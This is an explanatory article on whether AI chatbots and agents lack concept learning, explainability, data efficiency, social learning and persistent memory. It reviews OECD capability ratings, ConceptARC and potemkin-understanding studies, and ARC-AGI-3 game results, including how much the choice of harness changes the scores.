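# Capacities that AI agents and chatbots are said to lack: concept learning, explainability, data efficiency, social learning and memory

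## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that people use through a conversation window. An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message, and use the results to continue its task. Companies now sell both for office work, programming, customer service and many other jobs.

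Critics of AI agents and chatbots often say that many practical jobs need a worker who can form a concept from a few cases, explain a decision, learn from little data, learn from other people, and remember what happened last week. They say current systems do not have all of these capacities at once. This complaint combines a claim about jobs with a claim about machines. If *r* is the level of a capacity that a job requires and *s* is the level that a system has, the claim is that for some real jobs *s* is below *r* for at least one capacity, however high *s* is for the others. Evidence can count against this claim by showing that the job does not need the capacity or that the system has it.

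The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, proposes a procedure like this in *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* (2025). Experts rate AI on nine five-level scales, then rate occupations and individual tasks on the same scales. For example, the OECD tentatively rates a teacher's task of adapting lessons to pupils with different needs at level 5 for language and social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. The OECD sees room for full automation if AI has every capacity a task needs, and expects people with the missing abilities to work alongside the machine if it has only some of them.

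*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper from 2026, combines such comparisons into a gap index for each occupation. A low value means that current AI comes close to what the job requires. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* lists values including 2.0 for production work, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for both legal and teaching occupations, and 6.4 for community and social services. The index measures potential exposure and does not forecast job losses. It also draws on all nine scales, including vision and handling objects, so a wide gap alone is not enough to identify which capacity is missing.

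### Where the claim comes from

The argument is older than chatbots. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016; journal version 2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues distinguished two ways of learning. A system that recognizes patterns finds features that go together with a label or a reward across many examples. A system that builds models works out how some part of the world operates, and can then use that model to explain what it sees, imagine what did not happen, and plan. They argued that human learning is mostly model building, and that the neural networks of the day mostly did pattern recognition.

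One of their two test cases was handwriting. A person who sees a single example of an unfamiliar character can recognise other people's versions of it, draw new ones, break it down into strokes, and invent further characters in the same style. Neural networks had come very close to human accuracy on the standard test of handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.2%, but that test's training set contains 6,000 images of each digit.

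The other case was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. A Deep Q-Network, a neural network that learns by trial and error from the screen and the score, played for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. Later variants reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score. But after two hours of play, the variant that eventually reached 83% was still below 3.5%, while random button-pressing earns about 1.5%.

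Two of the researchers then tried the game themselves. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and within 15 to 20 minutes of practice they had sessions of 7,810 and 6,710 points, against the professional's average of 4,335. This was an informal trial on two people with a stake in the outcome, so it should carry little weight as a measurement. It does show how many capacities one small game can involve. The human player forms a concept of what the floes and the fish are for, needs little data, and learns from watching an expert. Lake and colleagues added that the player can also explain the game to a friend, or switch at once to a new goal such as finishing with the lowest possible score. They were already making a claim about a combination, since they wrote that the ingredients behind this were missing from most learning systems and "certainly not all present together".

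One reviewer of an early draft thought the comparison unfair. A person comes to the Atari game Frostbite after years of solving related problems, whereas the network starts from nothing, so they are not really doing the same task. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People never start from scratch, and a machine that is to learn like a person has to face the kind of task that people face. The exchange matters more now because language models do not start from scratch either. They have processed an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives them a task. It is still an open empirical question whether that text can substitute for a person's prior knowledge, and results from a network that had seen only one Atari game cannot settle it. Lake and colleagues expected that future networks might acquire the abilities they described.

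Forbus, in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, a chapter in an OECD volume of 2021, carried the argument from games to work. Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, listed three limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers:

- Brittleness, meaning that small changes in the input can produce very different outputs. A few patches stuck on a stop sign can lead a vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign.
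- Data efficiency, which he compared to fuel efficiency: the amount of data a system needs to reach a given level of performance. By his estimate a person would have to live about 6,800 years to see as much Go as the program AlphaGo did.
- Explainability. Deep learning systems consist of masses of numbers with no clear interpretation, so people struggle to find out why an error occurred and how to fix it.

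He contrasted this with a human assistant learning a routine office task. The assistant doesn't need hundreds of examples, let alone millions, and learns through ordinary speech, sketches and gestures. The other two capacities appear later in the same chapter. Forbus wrote that professionals pass on much of their tacit knowledge through apprenticeship, and that engineering, medicine and law all draw on personal experience that AI systems would have to learn to accumulate.

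Forbus also conceded that people cannot always explain what they have learned either, and that for many skills it is enough to measure performance. But scientists, engineers, lawyers and doctors are obliged by their professions to give reasons. A lack of explainability may therefore rule a system out of some jobs but not others.

Both texts discuss older systems than those now on sale. Lake and colleagues discussed networks that researchers trained anew for each game, and the language model in Forbus's chapter was GPT-3, from 2020, whose output he called locally plausible but often globally incoherent. The complaint is still made, but its emphasis has changed. Memory was not among the core ingredients in 2016, but it now comes first in the chapter on limitations by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for a graduate course. They write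 that a language model is a function whose output depends only on its input, which leaves it "memory-less between calls". They add that a model's stated reasoning may not be what caused its answer, and they connect such weaknesses to particular jobs. They regard explanations as essential in medicine, and they say that a faulty model in financial trading may go unnoticed for some time, because a single loss can come from bad luck as easily as from a bad model.

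*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research literature and produces an overlapping list. It includes weak persistent memory and the difficulty of learning new things after deployment without damaging what the system already knew. The survey reports no new experiments, so it is better as a guide to what needs testing than as proof that a given product falls short.

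### What an agent consists of

Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent simply as a language model plus a harness. Much of the disagreement about what agents lack arises because critics have different parts in mind.

The model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, work through problems and use tools. Once the model is in use, the weights normally stay fixed, even when a user corrects it.

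The text that the model works from does change from moment to moment. The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, and it may hold instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and the results of the model's own actions. A model can get better at a task by using examples in this window. A model shown how a firm coded three invoices may well code the fourth correctly, although its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the window.

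An agent is a model run in a loop in which it uses tools and reads the results. The harness is the software that runs the loop. It assembles the model's input, passes commands to a browser or a database, and feeds the output back in. It also controls what the system stores and what the model may do. On a long job, the context window eventually fills up. The harness often handles this by compaction, replacing older text with a summary so that the agent can continue. The model cannot use anything the summary omits unless the harness has saved it elsewhere, for instance in a file that the agent can search.

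### Five capacities, defined by what a system would do

Forbus's office assistant is a convenient test case for definitions. Suppose that the task is to check employees' expense claims.

Concept learning means learning a general rule or category from a few cases and applying it correctly to new ones. After seeing three rejected taxi receipts, a system with this capacity would reject a fourth that breaks the same rule, even if it came from another city in another format. It would also accept a receipt that looks like the rejected ones but follows the rule. This second test matters as much as the first, because a system that had only learned to reject one taxi firm's logo might pass the first by luck.

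Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system gave a particular output. One way is to ask the system, but a fluent answer is weak evidence of the real reason. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text may have played no part in producing the answer. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the real ones. If a system says it refused a claim because the receipt had no date, and that explanation is faithful, then adding the date should normally change the outcome.

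Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A data-efficient checker would be reliable after a morning's worth of claims. For language models, there is disagreement about whether to count only the examples of the new task or to include all of pre-training as well. Counting only the new examples can make a model look as quick to learn as a person, but including pre-training puts it far behind.

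Social learning is learning from other agents or people by observation, advice or teaching. The checker would watch how an experienced colleague deals with difficult claims, take advice, and then do better than it would have alone. It would also need a way to discount a colleague who is wrong.

Persistent memory is information from earlier sessions that a system keeps and can use later. If the checker had persistent memory and someone told it on Monday that the travel allowance had gone up, it would apply the new figure on Thursday without a reminder. A system can keep a record without benefiting from it, however. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use, without losing earlier abilities (a loss researchers call catastrophic forgetting). One can measure the benefit as a gain, which is the score of a system that keeps its experience minus the score of the same system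 without it.

These capacities overlap. A receipt checker that forms the right concept from three receipts is also data-efficient on that task, and a system that forgets a colleague's advice can't use it next week. When an agent fails at a whole job, the failure therefore seldom points to one missing capacity, and researchers have to build narrower tests to find the cause.

### What "lacks" can mean

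Sometimes "lack" means that a system cannot do the thing at all. A language model with no harness cannot recall yesterday's conversation, because nothing from yesterday is in its input. Claims this strong are the easiest to refute, because one clear success is enough.

More often critics mean that a system does the thing worse than people do. Such a claim needs a human comparison and a stated measure, and the choice of measure can decide the result. The Frostbite network that reached 96% of the professional's score, for example, needed far more hours of practice than he did. Reliability is another possible standard. According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, which describes systems as of November 2024, a system earns a level only if it shows most of that level's features consistently and reliably. By that rule, an ability that works only most of the time may not count.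 A summary score can also hide the kind of gap that critics complain about. The OECD's experts noted that language models had "an incapacity to learn dynamically", but still placed them at level 3 of 5 for language because they met most of the other conditions.

In a third sense, a system lacks a capacity if it needs outside software to have it. Memory is the standard example. Akinrele and colleagues count it as a gap that memory "remains largely external to the model" and is, in their view, poorly integrated with the model's reasoning. But if an agent is a model plus a harness, then a notebook that the harness maintains is part of the agent, so the agent has a memory. An employer has little reason to care where the memory is kept as long as it works. An outside memory can fail when the search retrieves the wrong note, or when the model doesn't use the right one. Complaints about external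 memory are most persuasive when they include evidence of such failures.

Models and harnesses change within months, so a finding in any of these senses holds for a particular model, harness and date. Most of the findings come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Forbus thought that no single test would suffice and asked for a battery of them. A single benchmark can mislead in at least four ways. If the test items or close variants were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall. A system can also take a shortcut to the right answer, as in the multiple-choice reading tests Forbus mentions, where some systems did almost as well without seeing the questions. The score also depends on the harness, because a weak one can hide an ability the model has and a strong one can supply an ability it lacks. Finally, once the best systems score close to the maximum,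 as they did on handwritten digits, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer measure the differences that remain.

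## ConceptARC: do right answers rest on the right concept?

The expense checker that had only learned to reject one taxi firm's logo could give right answers without grasping the rule. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also distinguishes right answers from understanding. In Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, she describes the core of understanding as "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". She and her colleagues have spent several years testing for this with puzzles made of small coloured grids.

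### How the puzzles work

The puzzles follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. The rules use basic ideas, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

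Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, saw two problems with the original puzzles. Many were hard even for people, and solving one was no evidence that the solver could use the same idea elsewhere. So they chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten easy puzzles by hand for each. Every puzzle has three test grids, for 480 in all. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that share a shape. In another, it keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid, and the solver copies both halves if they match but only the left half if they differ. A program that is good at matching shapes but has no wider idea of sameness should do well on the first and badly on the others.

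One ConceptARC puzzle shows a strip of coloured cells, and the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Language models usually receive the grids as numbers, with 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green. A simplified version might have two examples, in which red-blue-red gives blue and blue-red-green gives red. The middle-colour rule fits both, but so does a strange shortcut that outputs the least common colour or, if several colours tie for least common, the one among them with the second-lowest number. In the first strip, blue is the only colour that occurs once. In the second, all three colours occur once and red has the second-lowest number. The two rules give different answers for the strip green-blue-red, where the intended answer is blue and the shortcut gives red.

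In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 gave essentially this shortcut as its rule for the full puzzle. Its answer was correct because both rules happened to produce the same result on the test strip.

In 2023, machines solved too few ConceptARC tasks for it to matter much whether their right answers relied on shortcuts. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives the overall scores as 91% for people, 52% for the program that had won an earlier ARC competition, and 25% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Moskvichev and colleagues had allowed everyone three guesses. They also found that many human errors were near misses. For example, one person copied an object to the right place but deleted the original. A solver can therefore grasp a concept and still give a wrong answer.

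### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models for both answers and rules. They posted the study in October 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* and later revised and retitled it. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 test grids. All three are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. The models received rows of numbers in the text condition and pictures in the image condition. The researchers tested them with and without being able to run Python code. For comparison, they used answers and rules from the people in the 2023 study, who had seen pictures.

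Team members then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but uses a different pattern, and a wrong rule does not fit the examples at all. The sorting takes judgement, but four team members who independently classified 192 rules agreed with one another 85% of the time on average. The stated rule also matched the model's answer grid in over 90% of cases, which makes the rules reasonable evidence, though not proof, of how the model solved the puzzle.

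The table shows the results with Python available and a medium allowance for reasoning. The three middle columns divide each solver's right answers, and the last column covers all 480 attempts, right or wrong. The text figures in that column are calculated from the shares Beger and colleagues report.

| Solver and input | Right answers | Right, with intended rule | Right, with unintended rule | Right, with wrong rule | Intended rule, all attempts |
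|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | unknown |

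The human score here is lower than the 91% reported in 2023 because only the first guess counts. On first guesses, o3 scored slightly higher than people when it worked from text, and higher still without Python, at 77.1%. But 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

Accuracy on text therefore overstates how often o3 found the intended rule. The model got 76% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for only 57%. The gap was similar for Gemini, but Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid. Accuracy puts o3 some 20 points ahead of Claude, although the two found the intended rule equally often.

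On images, by contrast, accuracy understates how often all three models found the intended rule. Gemini got only 5.8% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, so a good rule still led to a wrong answer. Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in 49% of o3's image attempts and 77% of Gemini's.

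Many of the unintended rules for text puzzles relied on the numbers that stand for colours, as in the strip puzzle. Others replaced a concept with something that usually goes along with it. One puzzle about overlapping shapes required finding the shape at the bottom of the pile. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This works when the bottom shape has the most cells hidden, but fails when a thin, sparse shape lies on top.

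Beger and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the original ARC puzzles with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols such as question marks and ampersands. Its accuracy in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%, though every shape and position stayed the same. The researchers call this test preliminary and suspect that the model had adapted too closely to the usual number format. Part of the drop may come from the difficulty of reading grids in unfamiliar symbols.

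### Correct definitions, wrong uses

In a grid puzzle, the model has to find a new rule. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, instead tested concepts that models already knew from training, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy.

Mancoridis and colleagues start from school exams. An exam has only a few questions about each concept, but teachers trust it because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one good question will reveal the mistake. The researchers call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Formally, let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept and *H* the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if the only member of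 *H* that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is *f*\* itself. If a language model can have an interpretation outside *H*, that interpretation may agree with *f*\* on every question in *S* and still differ from it elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

The researchers first tested whether models could define a concept, since a person who can define a haiku properly can normally recognise one. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong when it had defined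 the concept correctly.

The rate was 0.40 for both producing and editing examples, and 0.55 for classification. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 mean chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the classification answers were wrong. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

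Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no stable idea at all. They had each model produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether the example fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. So even in early 2025, the instability was far from universal. A consistent model could still use concepts wrongly, as DeepSeek-R1 did in editing, where its potemkin rate of 0.52 was one of the two highest.

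In a second, automated procedure, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The potemkin rate was 0.62 on the scale where 1 is chance. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, because the procedure misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. But it also counts every disagreement as a failure of understanding, and some may be ordinary mistakes.

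A single definition is arguably too little evidence of understanding, even in a person. When Mancoridis and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone, which also required several correct classifications, performance on further questions improved only modestly. Their reply to the objection that the tasks are too hard is weaker, because they did not give the tasks to a human comparison group. Instead, they present examples of errors that they think a person who understood the concept would not make.

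### Repeats on models from 2026

Any score on ConceptARC since 2023 may partly reflect memorisation, because the puzzles are public. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish between finding a rule, applying it and having memorised the puzzle. Two studies from late 2026 separate these better, using newly written puzzles and newer models.

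Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, posted in September, combined the grid puzzles with the potemkin idea. They gave 400 public ARC puzzles to five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Besides solving the puzzle in the usual way, a model had to use its rule in five others:

- write it as a computer program
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it
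- produce a new pair that does
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand, the models passed all five on 1% to 8%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a solver that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything and retested it in two ways. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different uses of the rule, and in 20.2% of trials with five repeats of a single use. Most of what the benchmark detects in this comparison is thus unreliability, and changing the use adds a little. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning settings to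 save money, so their scores are probably not the best they could achieve.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) returned to the original 16 concepts in *ConceptARC at Scale*, posted in November. They built a program that generates puzzles, used it to make 100 new ones for each concept, and checked these by hand. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, so a shortcut that works by luck has more chances to fail. They tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but not the strongest proprietary ones.

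The best of the eight, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It did not necessarily miss the rule in the other 77%, since a solver that knows the rule and slips on one grid in ten would complete all ten only about 35% of the time. It scored 83% on the concept "center" but only 40% on "order", 36% on "same and different" and 33% on "count". Across the eight models, average accuracy was 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. The models could have done better on the old puzzles because they had memorised them, though at least the counting puzzles may also be harder because their answers have a more complicated format.

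Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the same puzzles. It could learn a general rule, but not from a few examples. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of cases when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24, far above any of the language models.

There is also evidence that language models form some abstractions of their own. Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B and found that it was more similar for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for puzzles with different operations in 73% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Grouping by the benchmark's concepts was weaker, at 65%. The researchers have not shown that the model uses these groupings to solve puzzles.

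### Do people do any better?

People take shortcuts too, and many of them are bad at putting a rule into words. In the 2023 study, Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 55 of 482 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations. In the 2025 comparison, nearly 19% of the human rules that accompanied right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. Leaving them out gives 9%. Leaving them out seems closer to the truth, because a vague explanation is weak evidence of a clever numerical shortcut, but the data are not enough to confirm this. The researchers also collected no rules from people who gave wrong answers.

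Another weakness of the comparison is that people saw pictures while the models did best with numbers. People given rows of digits might also notice patterns in the digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but reply that they are questioning the inference from a high score to humanlike reasoning, which others have drawn from scores on the same number format. Their image results give the objection some support. The share of Gemini's right answers that came with unintended rules fell from 19.7% on text to 3.6% on images, about the human level. However, Gemini had only 28 right answers on images, and o3's share hardly changed.

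A deeper objection is that "intended" only means what the designers had in mind. A few examples never determine a single rule, and a model that finds another rule that fits has made no logical mistake. Beger and colleagues do not count unintended rules as incorrect, and they note that unfamiliar patterns can be valuable in science, such as in work on protein sequences. When several rules fit, the stated policy of *ARCANA* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, is to choose the one most natural to humans.

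The PotARCin experiment in the 2026 results tests how far this defence holds. Beger and colleagues looked at cases where a model had written a program that solved all of a puzzle's original grids but then gave a wrong answer in another test. If the model was following a different but valid rule, its answer should have matched that program's output. On the public puzzles, this happened in 21% of the wrong answers. In the rest, the model contradicted the rule it had written down.

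## ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The designers of grid puzzles like ConceptARC's choose the examples the solver sees. Workers often have to find their own examples, as when someone who inherits unfamiliar software gradually works out what it is for by clicking on things and watching what changes. ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark in the series François Chollet began in 2019, tests this kind of learning with small video games that come without instructions.

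### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet published his original puzzles with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Under this definition, skill at any one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by giving a system enough data or practice, as they did with Frostbite. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded and that now runs the benchmarks, applies the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its paper introducing the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

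The foundation now calls the 2019 puzzles ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a handful of examples, so neither memorised answers nor statistics from a large training set should help much. Among language models that answered without reasoning first, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then made rapid progress. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has rules that take several steps, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best competition entry that year scored 24% on it. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on the first benchmark and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The foundation suspects that some of this success came from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles.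 While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for.

### How a game works

At each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, as a picture for people and as text for models. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The foundation tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning. Apart from the grid, the model receives only the number of the level it has reached.

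In one game, clicking on certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured parts. A new player has to click around to find out what each cell does, guess which arrangement would complete the level, and plan the right order of clicks to reach it. If nothing happens when the player reaches that arrangement, the guess was wrong and the player has to make another.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine new elements with what the player has already learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were less strict about the first level. The public can play 25 of the games as a demonstration. Official results for commercial models come from another 55 "semi-private" games,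 which the companies' servers receive during a test but the public never sees.

### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent takes to finish each level and compares that count with the number people needed, because an agent that tries everything will eventually solve many games by chance. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes.

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle (the slower of the middle two if the number is even) as the human baseline, *h*. If an agent finishes the level in *a* actions, its score for the level is

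*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

A level that the agent does not finish scores zero. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that finishes in 30 scores (20/30)² = 0.44, or 44%, and one that finishes in 60 scores 11%. An agent that finishes in 15 would score 178%, but the score is capped at 115% so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. (The paper's formula squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum, as does *VISTA* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark.) To save money, the foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

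Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. If the agent that took 30 actions did so on the fourth level, it would earn 44% of 4/15, or about 12 points out of 100. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that completes only the first four levels gets at most 10/15, or 67%, however well it plays. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

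The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of its ten testers finished every level, so a typical person might not score 100%. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says people reliably score above 90%, but gives no calculation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI's lower figure is more believable because the formula's baseline excludes people who failed, and squaring further lowers the score of anyone slower than that baseline. A model that scores 60% may therefore be doing better than the average tester.

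### From 0.5% to nearly 100% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the leading language models could hardly play. In the April revision of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scores highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. A model that matched people on the first level of every six-level game and then got stuck would have scored 4.8%.

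*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the series from the same month, concluded from an earlier trial of the games that machines lag behind people because they lack "autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". Alberto's article, written when GPT-5.6 Sol had just reached 7.8%, noted that the trend would bring scores close to the maximum by the end of the year. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebra, wrote its own equations for reflections, and solved five games that no model had solved before.

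OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Several models have since shown a similar difference.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, rescored April | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
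| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the high scores from October and November. The Standard figures for those models should be read with a little more caution, because they come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a short report on the news site Paktechstan about results the foundation announced on 4 December.

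### What the second harness adds

OpenAI had complained about the official test in July. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, and the official harness deleted this reasoning right after the move. At the next turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell there is room for about 40 grids. If a game takes more moves than that, the model can no longer see the early experiments from which it learned the rules.

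OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The first keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the second uses compaction instead of deleting the oldest messages. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result of its own test. ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from its official testing to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

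ARC Prize itself ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses and also found a large difference. Its Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model. The model can write visible notes and carry them through the game, but it has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management designed by the model's developer, which for Astra means keeping private reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize does not let models run code or search the web unless it announces otherwise. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 for the whole set, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run.

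### Whose ability is it?

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model was the same in both runs, and only how much of its own thinking it could keep differed. On this reading, the ability belongs to Astra, and the Standard harness hid it. Keeping a model's own thoughts is different from giving it hints. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness tailored to particular games, which researchers at Duke University built after seeing three of the public ones. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, brought Astra close to a perfect average across 55 private games.

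The Standard results also suggest that Astra's loss of its earlier reasoning was part of the problem. It scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, but only 17.5% at the low reasoning setting. ARC Prize does not explain the difference. Perhaps with reasoning turned off, the model does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. But ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

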